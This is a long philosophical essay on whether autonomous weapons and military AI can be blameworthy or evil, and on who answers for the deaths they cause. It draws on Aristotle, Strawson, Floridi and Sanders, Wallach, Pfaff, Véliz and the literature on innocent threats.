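# Blameless machines in war: whether a destructive AI system can be innocent, and who answers for what it does

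## What does it take to deserve blame?

Responsibility for military artificial intelligence becomes a problem in ethics and the law of war when a partly autonomous weapon or targeting program contributes to a wrongful death and people ask who, if anyone, deserves the blame. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that attack without a person's approval. Anews reported that in November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, gave its expert group two more years to work on rules. It is still undecided whether those rules will be binding.

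Philosophers were asking what it takes to deserve blame long before the question came up for machines. Most of their conclusions are about people, such as drivers, drunks, soldiers and small children. These conclusions apply only partly to machines, and a fair amount of the difficulty comes from using one word in too many senses.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Deserving blame takes more than causing harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on blame for the mistakes of AI systems, gives the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is responsible only in the sense that she caused the deaths. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would be blameworthy, meaning that she would deserve blame, and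 other people could justly condemn or punish her.

Courts decide legal liability, which is whether the law attaches a penalty or a payment to what happened. Liability and blame can each exist without the other. In many countries, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody in the factory was careless. A man who mocks a grieving friend deserves blame even though he breaks no law.

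People also use "responsibility" for a duty to answer for a harm or repair it. Such duties often come with a position, and the chapter's term for them is role responsibility. A teacher must keep a classroom safe, for example, and the scientist must check her tubes for cracks. The laboratory's director, who was on holiday when the tube broke, may have done nothing wrong and still owe the families an explanation, compensation and a safer building. She would also deserve blame if she had known about cracked tubes and ignored them, but the families don't have to prove that for her to owe them an answer.

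According to the chapter, blame requires having helped to cause the harm, in a sense of "cause" broad enough to include giving the order. The philosopher Christopher Kutz doubts this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. His example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. The raid used far more aircraft than were needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz would judge the pilots by the overlapping intentions with which they took part. Other philosophers argue that each person's causal contribution matters, however small. The same dispute arises over any weapon that hundreds of people design, buy, approve and switch on.

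### Control and knowledge

Aristotle gave the classic account of when blame fails about 2,400 years ago, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that people praise and blame voluntary acts but pardon, and sometimes pity, involuntary ones. He thought an act was involuntary if it happened under compulsion or through ignorance. Modern philosophers have turned this into two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, and usually treat the pair as both necessary and sufficient.

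A person lacks control when the cause of an event lies outside them and they contribute nothing to it. Aristotle's example is a man carried off by the wind. Similarly, if a bus driver brakes hard and a passenger is thrown forward, knocking an old man to the floor, the passenger causes the fall but performs no action.

Aristotle counted few acts done under pressure as involuntary. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm would never do so in fair weather, but he still chooses to do it, as any sensible captain would. A man who obeys a tyrant's order to do something shameful because the tyrant holds his parents and children hostage also chooses to act. Aristotle called such acts mixed, but closer to voluntary. He allowed pardon when the pressure is more than human nature can stand, but held that there are some things a person should die rather than do. On this view, a soldier who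 fires because an officer has threatened him has still acted, and the question is whether to pardon him.

A person can have full control over an action and still not know what they are doing. Aristotle mentions a man who set off a catapult when he meant only to show how it worked, and someone who killed a patient with a drink meant to save him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a modern example, in which John freely presses a button on the wall of a gym, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm.

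To be blameworthy, John would plausibly have to know what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it and, on some views, that he could do something else. Philosophers disagree about how precise his foresight must be. Some hold that he must have expected a broken arm, or at least something of that exact kind. Others think it enough if he realised that somebody might get hurt. These positions seem to differ little in the gym, but they differ much more for an officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will hit.

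Ignorance does not excuse people who brought it on themselves. Aristotle reports that lawmakers doubled the penalties for offences committed while drunk, since the offender could have stayed sober, and that they punished the careless because they had "the power of taking care". He held that only ignorance of particular facts excuses, such as not knowing who is standing there or whether the spear is sharp, and he did not pardon ignorance of right and wrong.

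Michael Zimmerman and other philosophers have drawn an awkward conclusion from this seemingly commonsense idea: people are to blame only where somebody knowingly did wrong at some point, and that may be rare. Suppose John was ignorant because he had thrown away the gym's operating booklet unread. Holly Smith calls this a benighting act, one that leaves a person ignorant later on. John is to blame for Mary's arm only if he is to blame for throwing out the booklet. According to the argument, he is to blame for that only if he knew at the time that it was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he did not know, he must be to blame for some earlier act that led to his ignorance, and the same condition applies to that act.

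Critics answer with the example of a babysitter who forgets that the baby has an allergy and feeds it the wrong food. She seems blameworthy even though she never thought of the danger. They also point out that if only conscious thoughts counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking. This second objection is hard to answer, because such a standard would excuse an officer who avoided learning about a danger by not reading the manual.

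### Justified, excused, exempt

A person can be blameless for several different reasons. One is having a justification, a reason that makes the act permissible. For example, a woman shoots a man who is about to kill her because she has no other way to stop him. She meant to do it and knew what she was doing, so she meets both of Aristotle's conditions, but she isn't to blame because she did nothing wrong.

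A driver delivers a parcel that his employer has described as medicine. It contains a bomb, which kills the people who open it. The delivery was impermissible, but the driver had no way of knowing about the bomb, and his blameless ignorance excuses him. He is a moral agent, meaning that his acts can be right or wrong and others can hold him responsible for them. He is not to blame for this act, though he remains open to blame for his others. An infant who grabs the handle of a pan and scalds her father is exempt from blame and needs no excuse, because she is not yet a fit target of blame for anything.

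"Freedom and Resentment" (1962), by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, explains why any of this should make resentment go away, and many later writers start from its explanation. Strawson set aside the old debate over free will and looked at what people feel when others hurt them. Having your hand stepped on hurts just as much when it is an accident, but you resent it much more if the other person meant to do it or did not care. Resentment is a response to quality of will, which is the regard, ill will or indifference towards others that an act expresses. It rests on a demand for a certain degree of respect.

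An excuse shows that the offender met the demand, even if it didn't seem so at first. The driver, for example, bore nobody any ill will. The demand makes no sense for an infant, and Strawson thought the same of some people with severe mental illness and of people with no moral sense at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that others take an "objective attitude" towards them, treating them as people "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Gary Watson, who developed Strawson's ideas in the 1980s, supplied the terms "excuse" and "exemption".

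Strawson was writing against the view, defended by Moritz Schlick in 1930, that asking who is responsible is just asking where punishment or reward would do some good. On that view, a well-trained dog would seem to be responsible for what it does. R. Jay Wallace objects that we blame a particular agent for a past wrong, whereas punishment or reward might do good when applied to anyone open to influence, including people known to be innocent.

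A weakness of Strawson's account is that it seems to explain being responsible in terms of the practice of holding people responsible. His critics ask how anyone could then say that a community's practice is mistaken. On the crudest reading, a society that came to resent its missiles would thereby make them responsible, which is a good reason to reject that reading. Wallace responds that responsibility does depend on human practices, but that those practices rest on a commitment to fairness, so blame can be unfair even where it is customary.

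Fairness does not settle every case. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, a sadistic dictator's son who grows up to be the same sort of tyrant and is happy to be one. He controls what he does and knows that it hurts people. Wolf argues that it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his actions are wrong. T. M. Scanlon and others disagree, arguing that the contempt JoJo shows for his victims is his own, wherever he got it, and is enough to make him blameworthy.

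Part of this disagreement may come from confusing different kinds of responsibility. Watson distinguished two, and David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argued for three. An act is attributable to a person if it shows something about her character. She is answerable for it if it reflects her judgement about what there was reason to do, so that others can sensibly ask her to justify it. She is accountable for it if others may demand proper regard from her and respond with anger or sanctions when she fails to show it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins* describes Shoemaker's later work as allowing that a person can be responsible in one of these ways and not in another. JoJo's cruelty is certainly attributable to him, but Wolf doubts whether he is accountable for it.

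Angela Smith thinks there is only one kind of responsibility. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker's article of the same main title, she argues that all moral criticism demands justification and so presupposes answerability. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" may be asking for a cause, but cannot expect the other person to defend their height. An engineer may be able to say what caused a missile to turn left, but whether it could ever make sense to ask the missile for its reasons depends on what one takes an agent to be.

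### What the machine does and what the person does

An attack involves finding an object, identifying it, deciding to strike it and firing. Systems called "military AI" differ in which of these steps they take over. A remotely operated drone may take over none of the important ones, since an operator can make every decision about targets and force from a distance.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person still authorises the attack. Its output might be a list of buildings with a score beside each. Requiring a person's approval does not ensure that they look carefully before giving it.

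Automatic defences protect ships, bases and cities against rockets, shells and missiles, which can leave only seconds to react. In automatic mode, the machine detects and selects targets, then fires at them. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch the system on, which part of the sky it covers and what kinds of object it may engage. Often someone also watches and can stop it, although they may have very little time to do so.

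Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval, so the launch can be the last step a person performs. As Anews explains, its operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. By this definition, a defensive battery in automatic mode is also an autonomous weapon, but it fires at incoming munitions from a place its crew has chosen, while other autonomous weapons may search for vehicles or people. It is often hard to tell from outside which kind of system was used. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a United Nations panel on Libya described a drone, the Kargu-2, that may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data link to an operator, though the evidence does not confirm that it did.

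Some of these weapons don't use AI and instead follow rules that engineers wrote out in full, such as firing at anything that approaches from a given direction above a given speed. Anyone who can read the program can work out how the weapon will respond to an airliner on the same course before it leaves the factory.

A system that learns is built differently. Engineers give a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, many images with labels such as "tank" or "bus". A training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. The network may have learned to recognize tanks by the gun barrel, or by the mud that happened to surround them in the photographs. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used, and that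 the patterns change if new data or corrections keep coming in. Engineers can stop the changes by freezing the network after training, but the patterns remain as obscure as before. They can also test the network, and the results are a good guide to how it will handle scenes similar to those tested, but a battlefield may not resemble them.

If the knowledge condition for blame requires foreseeing the particular harm, an officer who sends out a learning weapon will often have an excuse, and so will the people who built it. Very few of them will have an excuse if the condition only requires realising that the weapon might kill someone it should not.

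None of that depends on whether the machine is to blame. The infant with the pan is exempt, but it is still fair to ask who left the handle within her reach. The driver with the parcel has an excuse, but his employer is a murderer. A guilty machine would not clear anyone else either, just as a guilty gunman does not clear the man who hired him. Sometimes no one is to blame, because the parent was careful and the pan tipped over anyway. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the worry that autonomous weapons may cause deaths for which no one is to blame, though someone ought to be.

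## Can a system that serves destructive ends be free of evil?

"Evil" is a much stronger word than "blameworthy". A driver who dents a parked car because she was looking at her phone deserves some blame, but nobody would call her evil. So showing that a weapon is not evil does not show that it is blameless.

People also use "evil" in two senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) explains. In the broad sense, anything bad is an evil, including a hurricane or a toothache. In the narrow sense, which people usually have in mind when they talk about massacres, only the very worst acts and characters of moral agents are evil. A rattlesnake can kill a child without doing anything evil in this sense. A missile that flattens a block of flats has caused evil in the broad sense, so the interesting question is about the narrow one.

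### The argument

The case for the machine can be put in three steps.

1. An agent is evil only if it acts from ill will or from culpable indifference to grave harm.
2. The system has no ill will and no culpable indifference.
3. So the system is not evil, whatever it destroys.

The words "whatever it destroys" are justified because the first premise concerns why an agent acts and sets no limit on the damage. We already judge people this way. A ship's pilot whose tanker hits a crowded pier because he had a stroke no doctor could have predicted is not evil, even if he kills more people than most murderers do.

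Philosophers disagree about the first premise. Some think that evil requires malevolence, and Hillel Steiner thinks that it requires taking pleasure in doing wrong. Critics reply that a serial killer who feels nothing while he tortures people is no better than one who enjoys it. The premise has to mention indifference to cover cases like Todd Calder's, in which someone routinely runs over pedestrians because their welfare doesn't matter to her. Claudia Card leaves motives out and defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". Her account would need a different first premise but leads to the same conclusion, because a thing that cannot do wrong cannot do an inexcusable wrong.

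Accounts that define evil by what the evildoer lacks cause more trouble for the claim that such a system is free of evil. Adam Morton holds that evildoers lack the inner barriers that ought to stop them from considering harming or humiliating others. Eve Garrard holds that an evildoer does not respond at all to reasons that should make her own motives count for nothing. An example is someone who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to keep her clothes clean, and to whom the child's life is no reason to act. Both descriptions seem to fit a targeting program rather well. It has no such inner barriers, and a child's presence affects its output only if engineers have designed it to.

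Morton's and Garrard's definitions exclude the program because they use the word "ought", which applies only where we can expect a response to reasons. We expect an adult to see a drowning child as a reason to get wet, but we have no such expectation of a program or a pond.

The second premise depends on the same distinction. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, describes a decision-support system that some American units in Iraq used to choose convoy routes, based on records of past attacks. Convoys had stopped using one of the most dangerous roads in the area, so the records showed no recent attacks there and the program rated the road as fairly safe. It recommended the road to a convoy, and soldiers died in an attack. The program could not care whether they lived, any more than a paper map could. An officer who knew the road's history and sent them down it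 anyway would have been culpably indifferent, because he was able to care. Pfaff describes this difference with the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase that people "give a damn".

The second premise requires only that present weapons bear no ill will, and it leaves open whether some future machine could. Getting from "not evil" to "blameless" takes another premise, that the system is not a moral agent. If that is true, the weapon is exempt from blame as an infant is, which is different from having its conduct examined and found innocent.

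### Useful for survival, useful for war

A weapon's usefulness also does not help to show that it is innocent. Its defenders may be right that it shot down the rockets, or held the border when there were too few soldiers to do so, and this may have been important.

If an enemy captures a battery of interceptors that protects a hospital from rockets and sets it to protect the guns shelling that hospital, its sensors and software stay the same. The battery is now useful to people with a terrible purpose, but it has not become wicked, since it had no will that could change. Usefulness doesn't establish innocence in people either, since a competent assassin is useful to his client but still guilty. Nor does uselessness establish guilt, since a weapon that misses everything is useless but has no guilt.

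A weapon's usefulness can help to justify people's decision to switch it on. Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a fully autonomous weapon cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate, since that depends on how important the objective is, what other means are available and what the deaths would lead to. He also doubts that it could reliably recognise an enemy who is trying to surrender. He still accepts that there may be emergencies in which launching such a weapon is proportionate, because a graver threat makes greater risks worth taking.

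As a condition, he requires the people who launch the weapon to face the worst that could happen and decide that it is worth risking, without giving in to wishful thinking about new technology or deferring to machines out of habit. Sometimes the risk will be too great. He gives survival great weight, but in those cases he thinks they should refuse the risk even if that means losing the war.

"Useful for war" is a weaker defence than "useful for survival", since an invader's weapons are useful for war too. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, Wendell Wallach grants that sending machines in place of soldiers saves the soldiers' lives, and calls this the most obvious moral good of such weapons. He adds that it makes wars easier to start, because a government that expects few casualties of its own has less reason to hold back. A weapon could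 therefore save lives in every battle and still increase total deaths by causing more battles.

Even a justified launch leaves something to regret. Biggar calls the destruction of human life a "grave non-moral evil", meaning that it is very bad whether or not anyone did wrong. If the launch was justified, the justification belongs to the people who decided to launch, and the machine didn't need one.

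### A landmine, a dog, a child and a conscript

Armies have long used means of killing that are not fully responsible for what they do. Comparing AI weapons with some of them helps show what sort of innocence a machine could have.

An anti-personnel mine can kill whoever steps on it, years after the soldier who buried it has gone home. Nobody blames the mine or needs to excuse it, because it has no beliefs about who is standing on it and cannot hold back. Wallach counts mines as the "dumbest" autonomous weapons. An AI weapon is a lot like a mine when it comes to blame, because a person activates it and a mechanism later determines who dies.

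Mines and AI weapons differ mainly in what their users can do with them. A mine responds to weight, so the person who lays it knows that it will not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. An AI weapon may be able to tell a tank from a bus most of the time, which lets a careful commander spare people whom a mine would have killed. It may also lead a careless commander to trust it in places where it confuses the two.

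Unlike a mine, a war dog sees, wants things and feels fear. If handlers train a dog to carry explosives under enemy tanks by feeding it under their own, in battle it may run to the tanks that smell like the ones where it was fed, and blow up its own side. The dog would be trying to do what it had learned, with no idea that it was killing anyone. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) makes the same point with a bear that takes food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts with a purpose, but it does not deserve blame for stealing, because moral requirements do not apply to it.

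An AI weapon that learned from examples resembles the dog, since its makers may find out only in battle what it learned. But the two differ in what we owe them. Dogs can suffer, so a dog is a moral patient, a being that can itself be wronged, and a handler needs a good reason to send one under a tank. Formosa and colleagues hold that only conscious beings are moral patients. They also deny that current AI systems are agents even in the modest sense in which a bacterium is one, since a bacterium adjusts its behaviour to keep itself alive while an AI system pursues objectives that its designers gave it. This is a demanding idea of agency, and many people would call a drone that hunts for vehicles an agent of some kind. Whether the drone is an agent makes little difference to blame, because the dog is certainly an agent and is still exempt from blame.

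It is less clear that a child soldier is free of all blame. If a militia gives a twelve-year-old boy a rifle and he shoots a villager, he may deserve no blame, because he is too young to judge well and adults may have beaten or drugged him until he obeyed. But a sixteen-year-old who enjoys the killing may deserve some.

Pfaff reports an argument by the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu that using AI weapons is morally equivalent to using child soldiers. International law makes it a crime to bring children onto the battlefield, however well they behave there. Liu thinks part of the crime is introducing "irresponsible entities" to a war, meaning beings that cannot answer for the harm they do. He argues that AI systems are irresponsible in the same sense, so states should ban them and punish people who use them.

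The comparison with child soldiers supports the claim that recruiters can do wrong by giving a weapon to a being that cannot answer for using it, even if that being never fires it. It describes the machine less well. Recruiting children is a crime largely because it harms the children, and a drone suffers no corresponding harm. A boy who survives may also grow up to feel remorse for what he did.

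Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression. In both cases others imposed the values, and the AI systems cannot examine or revise the ones they received through their training data and feedback. But JoJo's upbringing as a dictator's son ruined a capacity for moral judgement that he would otherwise have developed, whereas a targeting network has no such capacity for training to ruin.

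A conscript is an adult and a moral agent, but his government forced him to fight, his officers tell him where to aim, and he may have no way of knowing that families are in the building. Ignorance may excuse him completely and threats may reduce his blame, although courts are reluctant to accept an order as a full excuse. An AI weapon seems to be in much the same position, since it did not choose the war and depends on other people's information.

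However, an excuse identifies something that stopped a person from doing better. Pfaff describes soldiers who burst into a room looking for an insurgent and see small children running at them with knives. If the village is Sikh, the soldiers may know that Sikhs often wear a ceremonial dagger, and may be able to tell from the way the children run that they are playing. A conscript who notices all this and shoots anyway has lost his excuse. A machine that registers several approaching figures with blades and fires has not ignored anything it understood. It is exempt, like the mine and the dog, and saying that it was only following orders is a poor defence because that suggests it could have refused.

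### Evil without an evil agent

One objection to this argument is that a definition of evil should start from the victim rather than the agent. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, call an action evil if it damages, or could damage, something's welfare severely and unnecessarily, whether or not the agent meant to do it.

Philosophers traditionally divided evil into moral evil, which people commit, and natural evil, such as floods and famines. Floridi and Sanders thought this left some cases out. In one of their examples, a computer monitor restarts during an operation because its software conflicts with another program, and the patient is in more danger until it comes back on. Nobody wished the patient harm, and it would be odd to call the restart a natural disaster, so Floridi and Sanders called it artificial evil.

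They accepted that some artificial evil, such as pollution, is just moral evil committed with tools, since it depends directly on what people do. But they thought an artificial agent that operates independently of its makers is more like a grown child, whose misdeeds we do not normally blame on the parents. They also compared such agents to pets, which can cause many kinds of harm without being responsible for it. On their view, an animal or a machine can be "derivatively evil" if it regularly causes evil, even though it understands nothing.

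Floridi and Sanders' main opponent is John Kekes, who holds that every evil action reflects badly on the agent. Since many people who do terrible things never properly chose to do them, Kekes has to give up the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do ("ought implies can"). Floridi and Sanders would rather keep the principle and accept that an agent can do evil without being responsible for it.

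If "evil" means what they say it means, then a weapon that keeps killing civilians is evil, and the conclusion of the three-step argument is false. But this is a disagreement about a word. They agree that such a weapon is not to blame, which is presumably what someone who calls it innocent cares about. It would be clearer to say only that its effects are evil, because most people will assume that something called evil deserves condemnation.

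Their suggestion that the makers of autonomous programs may escape responsibility is harder to accept. They argue that someone who gives away a coin can hardly be responsible for what another person decides by tossing it. That's usually true, but a man who tosses a coin to decide which house to bomb is responsible for the bombing, and so is a friend who lent him the coin for that purpose. They were also writing mainly about software on the internet. They thought people could trace a physical machine's behaviour back to its origins, and in 2001 they regarded machines that adapt themselves as little more than science fiction.

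### Weapons that are wrong in themselves

Wallach has proposed that the world treat the offensive use of autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, or wrong in itself and not merely because a law forbids it. His other examples are rape and the use of biological weapons. He argues that machines lack empathy, cannot tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and cannot weigh civilian deaths against military gains. He adds that machines cannot be held responsible for what they do, so it is immoral to delegate life-and-death decisions to them.

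This last reason depends on the machine being blameless. Wallach thinks it is wrong to let the weapon choose whom to kill because it cannot answer for the choice. His position is therefore compatible with the weapon not being evil. He condemns the practice of using it, and people are responsible for that.

The practice may not be wrong in itself. Wallach would make exceptions for defences against incoming missiles, such as Israel's Iron Dome, and perhaps for weapons that attack only unmanned submarines or that protect refugees. Similar exceptions for rape are difficult to imagine. The exceptions make more sense if the wrong is letting a machine choose to kill people, since an interceptor normally destroys a missile. But protecting refugees might well involve killing their attackers, so that exception needs another explanation.

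Pfaff does not think autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, though he admits that they will sometimes cause unjustified deaths even when everyone involved has done their job properly. Some critics say that nobody should use a weapon without full awareness of the target area and the means to call off an attack. Pfaff replies that soldiers rarely have such awareness and that a rifleman cannot call back a bullet. He also cites Geoffrey Corn's argument that the rules of war include a state's right to defend itself and others, as well as limits on how it may fight. *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, an essay on the other side, argues that fully autonomous robotic weapons are inherently unlawful and unethical under existing standards, even if they might one day follow the rules better than soldiers do.

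That promise would answer part of Wallach's case. If a machine became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, his complaint about discrimination would no longer hold, but his complaint about responsibility would remain, because even an accurate machine can be unable to answer for what it does.

Other critics of these weapons object that a machine's victim dies without anyone having considered him as a person, which they think is an insult even if he was a legitimate target. The concern is real, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away does not know whom she will kill either. The objection may show that we already accept too many long-range weapons. In any case, the insult would come from the people who chose to kill the victim with a machine.

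### The makers' values

People build a weapon because they want something that kills, and they design it to kill certain things and not others. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to improve intelligence and targeting, and Pfaff says it did so because its employees did not want to be "evil". If building such a system could be evil, one might think that the system itself contains some of that evil.

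A weapon can reflect its makers' values. Engineers might set a limit on how many civilians an attack may be expected to kill, and program the weapon to hold fire above it. Biggar argues that no fixed number could make every attack proportionate, because circumstances vary too much. But some limits are worse than others. A limit of fifty civilians for each enemy soldier would show anyone who read the specification that the weapon's makers held civilians in contempt.

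The contempt would belong to the people who chose the number. A blackmailer's letter expresses his malice and may disgust us, but the letter itself is not malicious. The weapon acts on the number, which makes it much more dangerous than a letter but does not give it an opinion about civilians. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar view through older stories about artificial servants, such as Talos and the Golem. It traces the ethical failures of AI to human design choices and to how people arrange accountability.

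A cruel design is evidence against the designer, as the objection suggests, but it doesn't show that every engineer who worked on the weapon did something evil. Calder distinguishes evil action from complicity in evil, and thinks that a person whose connection to the victim's harm is too remote can be guilty only of complicity. A programmer who wrote the code for the battery indicator may not be guilty of either.

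### Arendt and thoughtlessness

In 1961 the philosopher Hannah Arendt went to Jerusalem to report for *The New Yorker* on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps. She concluded that he was "terrifyingly normal" rather than a monster, and that "sheer thoughtlessness" about what he was doing had made him one of the greatest criminals of his time.

If thoughtlessness can be evil, an AI weapon might plausibly be evil. It processes the people it kills as entries in a table, without thinking about what is happening to them. It might even seem worse than Eichmann, who was at least capable of doubt.

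Eichmann's thoughtlessness was culpable because he was able to think. Arendt said that thoughtlessness was by no means the same as stupidity. Eichmann could have asked himself what happened to the people on the trains, and he had years to do so. We don't call a train thoughtless for carrying them, because the word criticizes only someone who was able to think and didn't.

Arendt's account is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who doubt that ordinary people can be regular sources of evil, and several who think self-deception plays a large part in evil. Self-deceivers avoid a truth by not making inquiries that might reveal it, or by ignoring evidence they already have. If Eichmann was deceiving himself, he did more to keep himself ignorant than Arendt's description suggests. That would make him even less like a machine, which has no unwelcome truth to avoid.

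Yacobi (2025), in *Moral Limits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, applies Arendt to the people around the system. He grants that AI systems neither hate nor intend harm, and adds that they do not care. He sees a danger that people will stop making moral judgements because a machine seems to be making them. An officer who approves forty recommended targets in an hour without asking where they came from fits Arendt's description much better than the software does. But Yacobi goes too far in saying that designers and programmers are fully accountable for whatever their systems produce. An engineer may have thought hard about the risks and warned the army about them, and the weapon may still kill someone she had tried to protect.

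### What blamelessness does not buy

When a court clears a soldier, he normally avoids punishment and may go back to his unit. A blameless weapon has no similar claim. If it has destroyed a bus because of an error that nobody could have foreseen, the army should take it out of service, and doing so is not unfair to the weapon. Its blamelessness also doesn't give anyone a reason to trust it.

Innocence also usually counts against killing someone, but philosophers have argued about how much it protects an "innocent threat", a person who is about to kill you through no fault of his own. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that you are lying on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die. You can move your awning to deflect him, but he will then fall to his death. Thomson thinks you may move it. She argues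 that because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, he has no right that you not kill him, even though he isn't at fault. She does not think you may kill a bystander to save yourself, because a bystander is not about to violate your rights.

Michael Otsuka disagrees in "Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense" (1994). The falling man is not doing anything, and he has no more control over where his body is going than a bystander has over the villain, so Otsuka thinks killing him is just as wrong as killing a bystander. This is hard to accept if you are the one on the deck, but it is difficult to explain how a man can violate somebody's rights merely by falling.

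Jeff McMahan holds that people lose their protection against defensive killing only if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, so the falling man keeps his. But someone can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. In "The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing" (2005), McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through freak bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. The driver has done nothing wrong, but she chose to drive, knowing that cars occasionally kill people. McMahan thinks this choice makes it permissible for the pedestrian to kill her if there is no other way to survive.

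None of this reasoning protects an AI weapon that is not a moral patient, so Thomson, Otsuka and McMahan can all agree that you may shoot it down. Thomson has to explain how the falling man loses his right not to be killed, but the weapon has no such right to lose. Otsuka objects to killing the man because it wrongs him, and would have no similar objection to deflecting a boulder with your awning. McMahan's question about whether the driver is liable to be killed makes sense only for someone who is normally entitled to live.

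The dispute does apply to the war dog, though people disagree about how strong a dog's claims are. It would also apply to a conscious machine, at least according to Formosa and colleagues. They also say a future machine could possibly be a moral agent without being conscious. Such a machine might deserve blame for killing people and still have no claim against anyone who destroyed it.

Stephen de Wijze has argued that torturing and killing a lifelike robot would be evil even if you knew it was not conscious. The usual reply is that the act harms nobody, so it is not evil, although someone who enjoyed it might well be an evil person. Neither view gives much reason to object when a soldier shoots down a drone to save his own life, since he is not torturing it.

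He may still have to consider other people, because the drone could fall on a house. Or suppose that the only way to stop an autonomous battery is to destroy the truck that controls it, and that a conscripted mechanic is asleep in the cab. He has never touched the controls and does not know that the battery is firing at a village. Thomson would have to say whether the mechanic is part of the threat or a bystander. Otsuka would consider it wrong to kill him in either case, unless enough villagers were at risk to justify killing a bystander. McMahan would want to know whether the mechanic had repaired the battery, and what he thought it was for.

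## Could the machine itself deserve blame?

An infant is exempt from blame because she is not a moral agent, and the argument that an AI weapon is blameless assumes that the weapon isn't one either. Philosophers have defended this assumption mainly by arguing that a machine feels nothing and so cannot understand what is wrong with hurting people, that it does not act for reasons, or that its values are not its own because somebody else installed them. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two are false. Other philosophers reject some or all of them, and a few think that machines already in use, or nearly so, can be to blame for what they do.

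### Understanding harm without feeling it

Philosophers of mind sometimes imagine a zombie, a creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. It could give money to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel remorse. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) concludes that neither such a creature nor an algorithm can be a moral agent.

Véliz argues that being accountable to other people requires recognising their claims on you, which involves understanding what it is like to be harmed. She thinks only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can understand this. Someone about to injure another person remembers what injury feels like and hesitates. For a system that feels nothing, "values" can only be a list of items with numerical weights. A robot that carries a tired woman's shopping is only following an instruction. It does not know what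 aching arms feel like and has no wish to relieve them.

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, also holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. He thinks something can be an agent without being a moral agent. He counts dogs as agents because they do things, but not trees, which only grow leaves. However, he thinks only people can deliberate about reasons.

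This line of argument depends on the claim that nobody can understand harm without having felt something. Véliz requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, for example, although he will never give birth. Someone born unable to feel physical pain would presumably qualify too, since he has known fear and grief.

Psychopaths are a harder case. Véliz says that they can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but cannot appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy. If that exempts them, a psychopathic soldier who murders prisoners for fun is as blameless as his rifle, which few people would accept. The exemption also fits badly with her minimum requirement, because psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that psychopaths may understand morality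 well enough and simply be bad moral agents. If they are exempt, she adds, it may be because they govern themselves poorly rather than because they lack sympathy.

Véliz also wrote in 2021 that you cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it one way or another. That claim is harder to defend now that people change what a language model does by arguing with it in plain English. She could reply that the words are just one more input to a system that does not care about them, but that reply assumes that caring requires feeling.

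Even if the argument succeeds, it exempts only machines that are not conscious from blame. Véliz admits that she cannot prove an algorithm feels nothing, any more than she can prove it of a rock, and she thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says otherwise. That seems fair for a program that labels photographs but may be less fair for some later system, because scientists and philosophers still disagree about which physical or functional properties produce experience, as Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) point out in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*.

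### Acting for reasons

In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because it will let him legally kill people of a group he hates. He obeys every rule and shoots only legitimate targets, but something is still badly wrong with the way he fights. They take this to show that a soldier's reasons matter as well as his results. An autonomous weapon would have no reasons, so something would be missing even if it always chose the right target.

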